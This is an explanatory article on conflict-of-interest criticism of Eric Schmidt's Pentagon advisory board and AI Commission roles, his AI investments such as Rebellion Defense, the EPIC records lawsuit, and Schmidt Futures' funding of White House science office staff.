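# Criticism of Eric Schmidt's government AI roles and his AI investments

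## Schmidt's government posts, his investments and the ethics rules

Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011 and then executive chairman, first of Google and later of its parent company, Alphabet. In 2016, while still at Alphabet, he became chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory board of outside technology figures, and he held the post until 2020. From 2018 to 2021 he also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Commission), which Congress created to advise it and the president. Over the same years, he and his venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, held stakes in AI companies, some of them federal contractors. Reporters, watchdog groups and Senator Elizabeth Warren called this a conflict of interest. Schmidt's side says he followed the rules.

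Both could be right, because "conflict of interest" can mean either a federal crime, with elements that a prosecutor has to prove, or a situation in which an outsider would reasonably wonder whose interest the advice served. Federal ethics law allows part-time advisers to be in many situations that fit the second meaning but not the first, and most of the argument about Schmidt concerns such situations.

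### What the two bodies could do

Defense Secretary Ash Carter appointed Schmidt to chair the Pentagon board in March 2016, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Seek Innovation, Organizational Strategies Through New Advisory Board*. Reisinger (2016), in *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt Will School Pentagon on Innovation*, reported that Carter and Schmidt were to choose the other members together and that the board was to stay out of military operations and strategy. Under the *Charter* (2016) of the Defense Innovation Advisory Board, as the board was first called, members advised the secretary and deputy secretary on organisation, process and uses of technology. They received travel costs but no pay, and had to give advice "in a manner that is free from conflict of interest".

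The Defense Innovation Board made no purchases itself. Its *Charter* (2020), dated April of Schmidt's last year as chair, stated that the board did not exist to advise on individual procurements. It also barred the Pentagon from giving the board any matter that would require a member to take part "personally and substantially" in a procurement, a phrase from the criminal conflict-of-interest statute. The 2016 charter had no such clause. But the board's work included identifying new technologies for the department, so its advice could affect what the Pentagon would later want to buy.

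The AI Commission had 15 members. Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon chose two and the Commerce Department one. Members of Congress chose the rest. Mac Thornberry, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, appointed Schmidt on 14 November 2018, according to C4ISRNET's *House leaders appoint new members to AI commission* (2018). Schmidt chaired both bodies for part of 2018–2020.

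The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence first met on 11 March 2019, according to its internal papers (2020). The papers also list the subjects Congress had assigned it, including American competitiveness in AI, with "public-private partnerships, and investments", and ways to encourage more spending on AI research. The law therefore required the commission to consider AI funding, whoever chaired it. Other members besides Schmidt also had a commercial stake in these subjects. They included executives from Oracle, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud, and Oracle and Amazon were then fighting in court over a Pentagon cloud programme.

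The commission had little formal power, but it did have influence. Its job was to carry out a review and report to the president and Congress. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that it had no "final and binding" authority and saw no sign that it had subpoena power. Congress had set the commission to end in October 2020 and then extended it by a year. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House subcommittees that the commission had drafted legislative text and executive orders to speed things along, and that Congress had already adopted a number of its recommendations.

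### Who profits from which holding

Press accounts often call a company "Schmidt-backed" without saying where the money came from. It can come from several sources, and who gains from the investment depends on the source.

| Vehicle | What it is | Who profits if a holding gains value |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation Endeavors | Schmidt's venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies | The investors in its funds, and the partners who manage them and take a share of the profit |
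| Personal investments | Stakes that Schmidt holds for himself, such as one in the logistics company Beacon | Schmidt |
| Hillspire | The family office, which manages the Schmidts' private wealth | The family, since the money is theirs |
| Schmidt Futures | A philanthropic organisation, separate from the venture firm | Depends on the legal form of whatever entity holds the asset |
| Family foundations | Charitable bodies that the Schmidts fund | The foundation, which has to spend the gain on charitable purposes |

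Venture funds divide their profits under private agreements that firms seldom publish. An outsider who learns that a company backed by Innovation Endeavors won a $10 million contract therefore cannot calculate how much Schmidt would make from it. The $10 million is also the company's revenue, not its profit, and the fund makes its money when it sells its stake.

Schmidt Futures is hard to classify. *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair*, a biography from the Special Competitive Studies Project, calls it a "philanthropic initiative" that Schmidt co-founded in 2017, which describes its purpose but not its legal form. A tax-exempt charity may not hand profits to its founder, while a donor who gives through a company he owns keeps whatever that company's investments earn. A grant brings the donor no investment return either way.

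### The criminal statute

Outside advisers usually serve as special government employees. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Government Ethics* (2021) defines them as people who perform temporary duties, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365. The status lets people advise the government while keeping their business careers. For example, the statutory limits on outside earned income do not apply to them, according to the ethics guide *Special Government Employees*. Both of the board's charters put its outside members in this category. The AI Commission's founding law called its members "Federal employees". In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Warren's office (2022) wrote that the Pentagon gives all its committee members the special status.

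The conflict-of-interest crime covers them all. Section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18* has these elements:

1. The person is an officer or employee of the executive branch, which includes a special government employee.
2. The person participates "personally and substantially" in a matter. Approving a contract counts, and so does making a recommendation or giving advice. An adviser cannot answer the charge by pointing out that somebody else made the decision.
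3. The matter is a particular matter: a contract, a claim, an application or something similarly focused on specific parties or on a distinct class of persons. Broad policy falls outside.
4. The person knows of a financial interest in the matter. It may be his own, or that of his spouse, minor child or general partner, or of an organisation he serves as officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee.

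The fourth element can cover a vehicle in the table whether or not its gains go to Schmidt. A founder never receives his foundation's gains, but if he is a trustee, the foundation's interest counts as his. Schmidt's seat on the board of Rebellion Defense, a military AI software company that Innovation Endeavors backed, would count even if he had owned no shares. The statute does not cover interests an official is unaware of, and someone whose managers hold stakes in hundreds of companies may not know about all of them.

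Violations carry up to five years in prison or a civil fine, which in 2022 was up to $110,107 per infraction, according to Senator Warren's office. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page of federal enforcement data, showed two for fiscal year 2026, which had not yet ended.

### Recusal, divestment, waivers and one narrow exemption

An adviser with a disqualifying interest can stay out of the matter (recusal) or sell the holding (divestment). The Pentagon uses recusal by default. Senator Warren's office noted, citing the department's ethics guide, that committee members sign a statement disqualifying themselves from particular matters that may affect any interest on their disclosure report. Recusal only works if the report is complete and someone compares it with the agenda.

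The adviser can also get one of two kinds of waiver under section 208. For the first, the adviser discloses the interest in full, and the official responsible for the appointment decides in writing, beforehand, that it is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the adviser's integrity. The second is only for special government employees on advisory committees and can cover even a large interest. The official reviews the adviser's disclosure report and certifies in writing that the need for the adviser's services outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone may request a copy of either waiver, though the agency can black out material exempt under the Freedom of Information Act. Warren later asked the Pentagon whether Schmidt had ever received a waiver.

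The waiver rules fit the AI Commission badly. A congressman had picked Schmidt for a body in the executive branch, an arrangement the White House (2018) pointed out when the president signed the bill. The text of section 208 does not make clear who would sign a waiver in that case. The second kind of waiver also requires a committee covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which makes such bodies open their meetings and records. Government lawyers argued that the commission was not covered. If they had been right, its members could not have used that waiver. The court rejected the argument in June 2020, well over a year into the commission's work.

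Schmidt's defenders might cite an exemption that requires no individual permission. Paragraph (g) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) allows a special government employee on an advisory committee to take part in a particular matter of general applicability (one that affects a class, with no specific parties), even if it affects his outside employer. The matter must not have a "special or distinct effect" on the employer beyond its effect on the rest of the class. The Department of Health and Human Services, in its official guidance, calls this the most significant of the exceptions for committee members.

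Paragraph (g) covers employment but not investments, even stock in the adviser's own employer. The regulation gives the example of an engineer at a large defence contractor who joins a Pentagon committee on the next generation of laser-guided missiles and owns $20,000 of his employer's shares. His salary alone would not keep him out, but because of the shares, he may not work on committee matters affecting the company unless he gets a waiver or fits a separate exemption for securities. One of those exemptions covers up to $15,000 of publicly traded stock, so it would not apply to a large stake in a private start-up. In Schmidt's case in 2018, paragraph (g) could have covered pay from Alphabet, but not his Alphabet shares or anything in a venture portfolio.

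FACA rules, which Senator Warren's office quoted to the defense secretary, make the agency head responsible for ensuring that someone reviews members' "interests and affiliations" against the ethics laws. The act, as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr et al* (2021), also requires provisions to keep a committee's advice from being "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest". An agency that neglects the review is responsible for that failure, which does not by itself make the adviser guilty of wrongdoing.

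The ethics rules for federal advisers can seem poorly coordinated, as specialists noticed long ago. The study *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989) started from the premise that the rules came from three sets of laws, on advisory committees, conflicts of interest and federal personnel, and that Congress had drafted none of them with outside advisers' conflicts in mind.

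### Disclosure, and the appearance of a conflict

Federal officials disclose their finances in one of two kinds of report, neither of which is a statement of net worth. Senior officials file public reports, which anyone can obtain, while less senior people in designated positions file confidential reports, which go only to the agency's ethics staff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a senior official must file the annual public report only after working more than 60 days in a calendar year, and a part-time adviser can easily work less than that.

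Schmidt may have disclosed an investment to the government even if the public was never told about it. Citing CNBC, Senator Warren's office wrote that he had disclosed his Beacon stake to the government, but that the public connected it with his board work only years later. Confidential filing is lawful, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the ethics staff caught a conflict, which leads to suspicion.

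Warren wrote that Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest" and that his investments and the lack of public disclosure "create the appearance" of profiteering, but she did not accuse him of breaking section 208. Her complaint about compliance concerned the Pentagon, which she said "may not have adequately followed" the FACA rules.

### An invented case

Suppose an unpaid adviser on a federal AI committee owns 5 per cent of a private AI company worth $200 million. Her stake is worth $10 million, and she has no waiver.

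**(a) She urges Congress to double federal spending on AI research.** The money would go to universities, laboratories and companies of every kind. Policy this broad is not a particular matter, so section 208 does not apply. If the new spending raises her company's value by 2 per cent, she lawfully gains $200,000. The AI Commission's recommendation to double non-defence AI research funding to $32 billion a year by 2026 is similarly broad, and objections to it are about appearance. The commission's call for "creating markets for AI" is slightly closer to being a particular matter, since sellers of AI are a narrower group than everyone who does research. Ethics officials could disagree about how narrow a group must be before policy becomes a particular matter.

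**(b) She urges a programme that only three companies could supply, hers among them.** These companies form a distinct and very small class. In a similar example in the regulations, an official on leave from a university may not help design a jet-propulsion grant programme if his university is one of "just two or three" likely winners, even though any university may apply. Paragraph (g) doesn't cover her, both because the effect on her company is distinct and because her interest is stock. She has to recuse herself, sell her stock, or get a waiver. No careful official would certify a $10 million stake as insubstantial. The second kind of waiver is more plausible if she is one of the few people who understand the technology.

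**(c) She recommends that the Pentagon give her company the contract.** This is clearly the crime unless she got a waiver in advance. A contract is a particular matter with specific parties, a recommendation is participation, and she knows what she owns. She would be guilty even if her company was the best choice or the Pentagon chose a rival, because the crime requires neither a corrupt motive nor financial gain. On a body with the Defense Innovation Board's 2020 charter, she should never have been asked who should get the contract.

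If a charitable foundation of which she is a trustee held the shares instead, the outcomes in (b) and (c) would be the same, even though she could no longer profit from them. If a venture fund held them and its manager had never told her about the purchase, she would commit no offence in either case until she found out.

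## Google, Rebellion Defense and the suit for the AI Commission's records, 2016–2021

The earliest complaint about Schmidt's government work concerned Google. During his first three years as chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, he was also a director of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Google was selling to the Pentagon. In 2017, the Pentagon employee in charge of ethics for the Defense Innovation Board began to object.

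### Roma Laster's complaint

Roma Laster, a former Marine who had been a military police officer in Somalia, was the board's designated federal officer. Her job was to make sure members obeyed the law and the ethics rules. Bandler, Tsui and Burke (2019) told her story in *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon*, an investigation that Fortune and the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published jointly.

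Besides Schmidt, Laster challenged Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive. In August 2017 she warned the chief of staff of Defense Secretary James Mattis that officials were about to swear Bezos in, although he had never completed the background check. The Pentagon cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Amazon said officials had told it that Bezos needed no security clearance. Because Amazon was Google's rival in cloud computing, it is hard to argue that Laster was biased against Google in particular.

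Schmidt and two other board members with Google ties toured military installations and met officials in sessions that no other company could attend. At a briefing on a data project, Schmidt asked which company provided the cloud service. When the briefer said Amazon, he asked whether they had considered other providers. The question was one of the things about Schmidt that worried Laster. She wrote a memo afterwards that flagged it as a "point of concern", since he was chairman of a major cloud provider himself.

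The memo is good evidence that the exchange took place, but the exchange was mild. Any technology adviser might ask a customer with one supplier whether it had looked at others. An official eager to please the chairman of Alphabet could take that question as a hint to consider Google, even if nobody named the company. Still, calling one question advice on a contract would be an exaggeration, and Bandler and colleagues did not report that the project changed supplier.

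The trouble between them started with the larger dispute, which was about access. According to three people who spoke to Bandler and colleagues, the Pentagon's chief of staff approved every stop on Schmidt's trips until Schmidt asked Mattis for free rein and got it. He and the board could then go anywhere and talk to anyone, except on the most secret programmes. Laster asked for clarification of the new directive. Three board members worked directly or indirectly for Google and two for the defence contractor United Technologies, and she feared that competitors would accuse the department of giving these companies an unfair advantage.

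Laster said in a grievance she later filed that Schmidt then threatened to go over her head to Mattis. She said her boss told her to stand down and never speak to Schmidt again, because he was a billionaire who "would never accept pushback, warnings or limits". In November 2017 the Pentagon removed her from her post with the board, though she kept a job in the department. The Pentagon denied her grievance.

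The Pentagon also denied that Mattis had extended Schmidt's privileges, calling them "no more and no less" than under the previous secretary, Ash Carter. Mattis's former press secretary, Dana White, said that all the members had "full access" and that Mattis had insisted on it. Neither the Pentagon nor White denied that the access was very broad. Laster's worry about vendors would apply equally if Carter had granted the same access in 2016.

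The reason she lost the post is less certain. An unnamed former defence official said it was because "she insisted on them following the rules". An unnamed Silicon Valley supporter described the dispute as a bureaucracy using rules to slow down progress. Michael Bayer, who had chaired another Pentagon advisory board and worked with her there, praised her character on the record, but his praise is not evidence of why she was removed.

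### Project Maven and the Pentagon's cloud

In 2016 Schmidt visited Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where he watched dozens of people monitor video from drones around the world. One of the visitors said that software could do most of this work better. A little over a year later, Google won a $17 million subcontract in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to identify drone targets with image recognition.

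Bandler and colleagues reported no evidence that Schmidt told Google what he had seen or helped it get the work, though the sequence of events they describe looks bad. Schmidt declined to be interviewed, but a person close to the board said he had been unaware of Google's part in Maven. Schmidt later said he had played no role in getting Google the contract, according to the journalist Jonathan Guyer in the American Prospect, a political magazine. Even if both statements are true, Google could have benefited indirectly from its chairman's knowledge of what the military lacked, which would be very hard to prove or disprove.

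Schmidt also gave advice that could have been worth far more than $17 million. At a private lunch in June 2017, he told Mattis that Google's lead over China in AI had shrunk from five years to six months, according to three people familiar with the lunch. He wanted the Pentagon to move faster and adopt cloud computing. The department then planned a ten-year, $10 billion cloud contract called JEDI. Chris Lynch, the Pentagon official who led the project, wanted a single provider and thought only Amazon, Microsoft and Google could do the job.

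Under the ethics statute, advice to buy everything from one of three companies comes much closer to a "particular matter" than broad advice to use the cloud. Bandler and colleagues attributed the single-provider plan to Lynch, not to Schmidt. Google did not profit from the plan. Its employees protested against Maven, about a dozen resigned, and the company withdrew from the JEDI bidding, saying that the Pentagon should split the work among several providers.

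### Rebellion Defense

Schmidt left Alphabet's board in June 2019. He had publicly predicted that people would found new technology companies "more in alignment with the mission and values of the military". A month after he left, according to Guyer, Innovation Endeavors invested in one, Rebellion Defense. Its co-founders included Lynch, who had just left the Pentagon. Another co-founder, Nicole Camarillo, still worked there while the company looked for investors, and its pitch advertised her current role at U.S. Army Cyber Command.

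Rebellion raised $63 million in 2019, $13 million more than its founders had hoped for. The investors included Schmidt's firm, Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and James Murdoch's Lupa Systems. Guyer did not say how much of the total came from Schmidt's firm. Schmidt also joined the company's board.

Schmidt's investment in Rebellion made the criticism harder to answer. Alphabet earned its money elsewhere and could do without the Pentagon, as it had shown by dropping out of JEDI, but Rebellion needed the Pentagon to buy more AI. Its founders described the company to investors as "an unconstrained 'Project Maven'" and told them that its success depended mainly on progress inside the Defense Department and its allies. Schmidt held two official positions in which he was urging the Pentagon to buy more AI.

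In an article published in early 2021, Guyer noted that Rebellion's website listed its key people and, beside Schmidt's photograph, linked to his profile on the Defense Innovation Board's site instead of giving a biography. Guyer also noted that in November 2020, the month Rebellion won an Air Force contract, President-elect Joe Biden named two of its employees to his transition teams. Victor Garcia helped coordinate the transition at the Defense Department, and David Holmes worked on the Education Department and the Social Security Administration. Amazon also had two people on the teams, Google had one, and the big defence contractors had none.

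Guyer thought the link suggested that there was "no firewall" between Schmidt's public and private work. It shows that Rebellion was happy for customers to know about his government post, but not that Schmidt approved the page or did anything for the company in his official role. Guyer also cited no evidence that Schmidt had arranged the transition team appointments, which were Biden's to make, and one of the two jobs had nothing to do with defence.

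Some critics of these appointments had commercial reasons to dislike Schmidt. Ken Glueck, who called it "sure odd" that a year-old start-up had two people on the teams, was an executive vice president of Oracle, which competed with Google in cloud computing and had sued over the JEDI contract, the project Lynch had led. Luther Lowe, who found the appointments "eyebrow-raising", ran public policy for Yelp, a persistent critic of Google. Their criticism may still have been right, since the appointments were public and anyone could judge them.

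The harshest remarks in the article came from anonymous sources. One, who knew the AI Commission's daily work, called it "kind of a shitshow" that produced useless content. An investor said that Rebellion's pitch was weak and that the founders were really selling their Pentagon connections. These are opinions, and readers cannot tell what the sources knew or whom they disliked. John Davisson, a lawyer at the nonprofit Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), said on the record that Schmidt had "many, many financial incentives" to make agencies adopt AI aggressively. EPIC was suing the commission at the time.

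Schmidt and Rebellion declined to comment. Guyer had noticed that the commission used Gmail and kept its reports on Google Drive. A commission spokesperson said the staff had chosen Google's products, which had federal approval, "without any input" from Schmidt. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair and a former deputy defense secretary, said the members monitored their meetings for potential conflicts of interest and avoided "improper discussions of particular commercial interests".

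Work's answer fits the narrow terms of the ethics statute but does not address Davisson's objection that Schmidt would gain if the government bought more AI from almost anyone. Work also described members policing one another, though several of them worked for companies that sold technology to the government.

Schmidt joked about his overlapping ties to Google and the military at the commission's first public event, in November 2019. Sitting beside a senior Google official and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run Project Maven, he said, "I work with and for both of them." He had left Alphabet's board five months earlier, so the remark suggests he still thought of himself as part of Google.

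### EPIC v. NSCAI

EPIC began asking for the AI Commission's records before Rebellion existed. It sent a request to the Pentagon in February 2019 and another to the commission in September. It wanted the papers prepared for the commission and access to its meetings. The commission acknowledged the request but did nothing more, and EPIC sued on 27 September 2019, in a case known as EPIC v. NSCAI. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) named Schmidt as a defendant only in his official capacity as chairman. The suit was about secrecy, and the court never had to decide whether he had a conflict of interest.

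The full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020, and EPIC noted that none of the meetings was open to the public. The commission also received more than 100 briefings in that period.

The government argued that the commission was not an "agency" and so was not subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument on 3 December 2019. Congress had set the commission up as an establishment in the executive branch, a category FOIA explicitly covers. In the same law, Congress had exempted a different body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from FOIA, which showed that it could write an exemption when it wanted one. The judge compared the government's invitation not to read the act literally to "a stranger offering candy to a child", as quoted in EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019). The commission began releasing records in January 2020.

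After losing on whether the commission was an agency, the government argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, so FACA, the advisory committee law, did not apply. This mattered because FOIA only requires a body to hand over existing records on request, while FACA would require the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its papers as it went along.

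The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), issued on 1 June, explains why the argument failed. FACA uses an older definition of an agency, which covers bodies with substantial independent authority. In 1974 Congress adopted a wider definition for FOIA alone. The AI Commission could only advise, so it met only the wider definition and could be both an agency under FOIA and an advisory committee under FACA.

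FACA exempts committees made up entirely of full-time or "permanent part-time" federal employees, and the government also argued that the commissioners were permanent part-timers. McFadden found that they were temporary and worked only intermittently, so the commission had to follow FACA's openness rules. The commission itself was temporary, it met every other month, and all its members had day jobs, including the outside careers that worried its critics.

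The full commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, after an announcement that EPIC (2020) credited to the ruling. The following year, the commission gave notice in the Federal Register (2021), the government's official journal, of the meeting at which it would approve its final report.

Schmidt seems to have been less attached to secrecy than the government's lawyers were. On 10 July 2019, before EPIC sued, he emailed the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, that they should hold more public meetings even though he thought the law did not require it. Bajraktari agreed, but the next two meetings of the full commission were closed. The court later found that the law did require public meetings. NSCAI released the email because of the suit.

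### What Schmidt's emails showed

Outsiders could hear the commission's debates at its open meetings, but they could not learn there what its members owned. In October 2020, more than a year into the case, EPIC and the commission agreed on a narrower request that covered all the members' financial and ethics disclosures, and the emails of Schmidt and four other commissioners: Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Andrew Moore of Google.

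The emails caused no scandal, but EPIC (2021) said they illustrated Schmidt's "close relationship with members of Congress". In mid-2019, for example, Schmidt and Work sent a thank-you note to the staff of the Senate's two party leaders, Mitch McConnell and Charles Schumer, calling them "our most important customer". In another email Schmidt recommended a close friend for a job.

Schmidt also sent comments on a draft of the commission's beliefs in August 2019. He wanted passages on AI chips, quantum computing and a national plan in case the supply of chips from abroad was cut off, and he argued for keeping American universities open to foreign students. In September he approved talking points that staff had written and asked for more on intelligence and military strategy. The talking points, which NSCAI (2021) released with his emails, called for more federal spending on AI research and faster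 adoption of AI in defence. In these emails, which run from May to September 2019, he did not promote any company he had invested in, although the commission blacked out some passages.

On 19 August 2019 Work sent Schmidt and Catz a summary of a report on the technology industry by PAX, a peace group. Schmidt replied in one sentence that all this would probably force "a separate new class of startups who are 100% bought into your vision". He did not mention Rebellion, a start-up of this kind in which Innovation Endeavors had invested the month before, by Guyer's dating. Three days later Bandler and colleagues reported that Schmidt was on Rebellion's board. Work may already have known about the investment, and Schmidt may have reported it to the ethics staff. Even so, the chairman of a federal commission was giving his deputy a prediction about the defence market while he had a financial interest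 in it coming true.

Eleven days earlier, Schmidt had forwarded to several colleagues Jeffrey Ding's critique of a newspaper article by Peter Thiel. Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI, complained among other things that Thiel promoted military AI without disclosing his interest in Palantir, which sells it. Thiel's fund was another investor in Rebellion. Schmidt added no comment, so the email does not show whether he agreed with Ding about disclosure.

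### The 38-page form

The commission never released Schmidt's financial disclosure form, which was "withheld in full", according to *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for EPIC (Winters, 2022). In November 2020 NSCAI (2020) sent EPIC 139 pages of records and withheld another 155 in full. EPIC learned from this release that Schmidt's form was 38 pages long. Most of the other commissioners' forms were 7 to 11 pages long, according to Guyer. In February 2021 NSCAI (2021) told EPIC that it had finished processing the request, except for some records on which it was consulting other agencies.

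Schmidt's critics often cited the length of his disclosure form. He had far more to report than his colleagues, so the ethics staff had far more to compare with the commission's agenda. The long filing also supports his side's claim that he followed the rules.

But the length of a disclosure form is a poor measure of conflict of interest. An investor with hundreds of holdings will fill many pages even if none of them does business with the government, while an executive whose fortune is in the shares of one large contractor may need only a few lines. The page count also doesn't show how many of Schmidt's holdings were AI companies, what they were worth, or whether he stayed out of any discussion because of them.

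Winters tried to fill the gap with a list of Schmidt's interests, including Rebellion, the AI company Abacus.AI, the data firm Civis Analytics and a 20 per cent stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. The list is useful, but it cannot replace the form, because Winters compiled it in 2022, after the commission had closed, and did not say when Schmidt had acquired each interest.

Winters wrote that Schmidt had the 38-page disclosure when he joined the commission. Schmidt was appointed in November 2018, and Rebellion did not launch until the summer of 2019. If Winters is right about the timing, the disclosure, which is the best-known document in the dispute, could not have included Rebellion, the investment that critics cite most often. Schmidt would have had to report it in a later filing.

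## Schmidt-funded staff in the White House science office, 2022

By 2022 both of Schmidt's chairmanships had ended, and his critics turned to the government salaries he was helping to pay. That year Alex Thompson, a reporter for Politico, published two investigations into Biden administration officials whose pay came partly from Schmidt Futures. The money was philanthropic and did not come from Innovation Endeavors, Schmidt's venture firm, so critics had to argue that he stood to gain indirectly, through what these officials did in government.

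### Two salaries and an unpaid consultant

Thompson's first article, "A Google billionaire's fingerprints are all over Biden's science office", appeared on 28 March 2022. It concerned the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which helps steer federal policy on AI. The article's main findings were that more than a dozen officials in the 140-person office "have been associates of Schmidt's" and that his charity had indirectly paid two of them. The watchdog group Protect the Public's Trust quoted these findings in its *Complaint* (2022) in a suit for the office's records.

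The term "associate" is imprecise. Some of the officials were current or former Schmidt employees, according to FedManager's *Lawmakers Urge POTUS to Nominate OSTP Director Amid Ethical Concerns*. Thompson also reported, as Winters noted, that two officials still worked part-time at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre whose board Schmidt chaired. But Eric Lander, the director of the science office, had run the Broad Institute before he joined the government, and his ties to it may explain their presence in the office more simply than Schmidt's do.

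Of the two salaries, the better documented is Marc Aidinoff's. Aidinoff was a former adviser to Joe Biden. In August 2021 Elaine Ho, a deputy chief of staff at the office, wrote in an email that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for him. Senator Charles Grassley (2023) quoted the email, citing Politico, in a letter to the office. Aidinoff arrived as a fellow of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington nonprofit. Six weeks later he became acting chief of staff, and the fellowship ended. The Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway* listed the chief of staff among the people on Schmidt's payroll, but by Grassley's account the outside money stopped when Aidinoff took that job.

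Ho's email, which matches one donor with one named person, is awkward for Schmidt Futures because the organization said it had "no control over specific appointments". But the email reads as though officials had already chosen Aidinoff and were looking for someone to pay him. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden's Science and Technology Office*, a summary of Thompson's article, also describes the office under Lander as trying to get Schmidt's foundation to pay some of its staff. The push for this funding seems to have come at least partly from the government.

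Tom Kalil, the chief innovation officer of Schmidt Futures, had a closer connection to Schmidt. He had worked in the White House under Presidents Clinton and Obama. Thompson reported that Kalil was an unpaid consultant to the science office until ethics complaints arose. The arrangement lasted four months, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Roundup Problematic COVID-19 Metrics and a Toxic Science Workplace* (2022).

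Consultants like Kalil are usually special government employees. If he was one, the conflict-of-interest statute required him to stay out of any particular matter affecting his employer, Schmidt Futures, such as a funding agreement with it. But the statute does not cover the private investments of the employer's owner, so Kalil could have worked on a matter affecting an AI company in which Schmidt had invested, as long as neither Kalil nor Schmidt Futures had a stake in it.

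### Rachel Wallace's complaint

Rachel Wallace, a civil servant for 21 years, had become the office's general counsel in August 2020, under the previous administration. The general counsel is also the office's chief ethics official, according to the federal Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2022). In internal emails that Politico obtained, Wallace described "significant" ethical concerns because Schmidt had financial interests in fields the office dealt with. She told Thompson that the legal team had noticed many staff with financial connections to Schmidt Futures and worried about the influence the organization could have through them. In one case, Winters wrote, the lawyers urged a staff member to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

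In March 2022, before Thompson's article came out, the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, filed a complaint on behalf of Wallace and other staff. It went to congressional committees and the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects federal employees. The Union of Concerned Scientists quoted its three charges: "repeated and knowing disregard of ethics rules", a toxic workplace, and unlawful retaliation against people who raised concerns.

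Only part of the complaint involved Schmidt's money. The Independent's *Whistleblower alleges bullying, ethical lapses at White House science office*, reprinted from the Washington Post, describes two of the ethics allegations. One was that Lander let staff take outside funding while they worked at the White House, despite Wallace's warning that this broke the rules. The other was that he made hiring and management decisions before the Senate confirmed him.

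A White House investigation had already upheld the complaints about Lander's treatment of staff, and he resigned on 7 February 2022. The American Institute of Physics reported that the investigators learned that several women had complained of demeaning behaviour. The investigators also judged Lander's demotion of Wallace to deputy counsel appropriate. Wallace believed Lander had mistreated her because she kept objecting to the ties with Schmidt, while Lander's lawyer said he had acted "completely lawfully". The finding of bullying makes Wallace a more credible witness, but it does not establish whether the salary arrangements broke any rule.

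An anonymous White House official told the Washington Post that Congress had provided "multiple pathways" for agencies to bring in staff from outside the government, and that ethics counsel had approved these arrangements. If so, the government's own lawyers disagreed about them. Wallace's case resembles that of Roma Laster at the Pentagon in 2017. Both were responsible for ethics, objected to dealings with Schmidt and lost their posts. The government did not accept in either case that the objections were the reason.

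### How a nonprofit can pay someone who works in a federal agency

Section 209 of Title 18 ordinarily makes it a crime for outsiders to pay a federal employee for doing government work. But the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which dates from the early 1970s, lets agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments, Indian tribes and nonprofits, and those employers may keep paying them. The act was meant to give agencies expertise they could not easily hire.

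The agency first signs a written agreement about the assignment. Guidance from the Office of Personnel Management requires the agreement to cover the assignment's goals, its benefit to each side, pay, supervision and how federal conflict-of-interest law applies. The borrowed person then works in the agency for a limited time under its managers. The outside employer can pay all, part or none of the cost.

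Companies cannot lend staff under the Act. This ruled out Schmidt Futures, which called itself philanthropic but operated through a Delaware limited liability company, according to *Working the Refs*, an investigation the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project published on 20 December 2022. Schmidt Futures instead gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, which as a nonprofit could place fellows in agencies and pay them. This was legal because the Act does not restrict who may donate to an organization that lends staff.

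The group nevertheless accused Schmidt of "exploiting" the programme. The programme presumably excludes companies to keep them from placing their own people in the agencies they deal with. The Federation's fellowships are consistent with that purpose as long as the Federation and the agency, not the donor, choose the fellows. Jonathan Lipman's fellowship at the General Services Administration is harder to defend, because archived web pages show that he worked for Schmidt Futures at the same time.

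Lipman's name disappeared from the Federation's online list between 23 and 29 March 2022, around the time of Thompson's first article, and the Tech Transparency Project suspected concealment. The timing is suggestive, but the group also found that the name of another fellow, who had no known link to Schmidt, disappeared a few months later, so the Federation may have had ordinary reasons for removing names.

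The conflict-of-interest statute also applies to officials on loan from other organizations, but it does not cover the interests of the Federation's donors. A fellow could therefore work on a matter that affected Schmidt's companies without breaking this law, even knowing that Schmidt was paying part of their salary.

### More than two dozen officials, and how much Schmidt paid

Thompson's second article, on 22 December 2022, reported that Schmidt had helped fund the salaries of "more than two dozen officials in the Biden administration" through the Federation. The Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 fellows, including some at the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy and Transportation. The Federation had recruited them through its Day One Project, which aimed to supply the new administration with policy ideas and staff.

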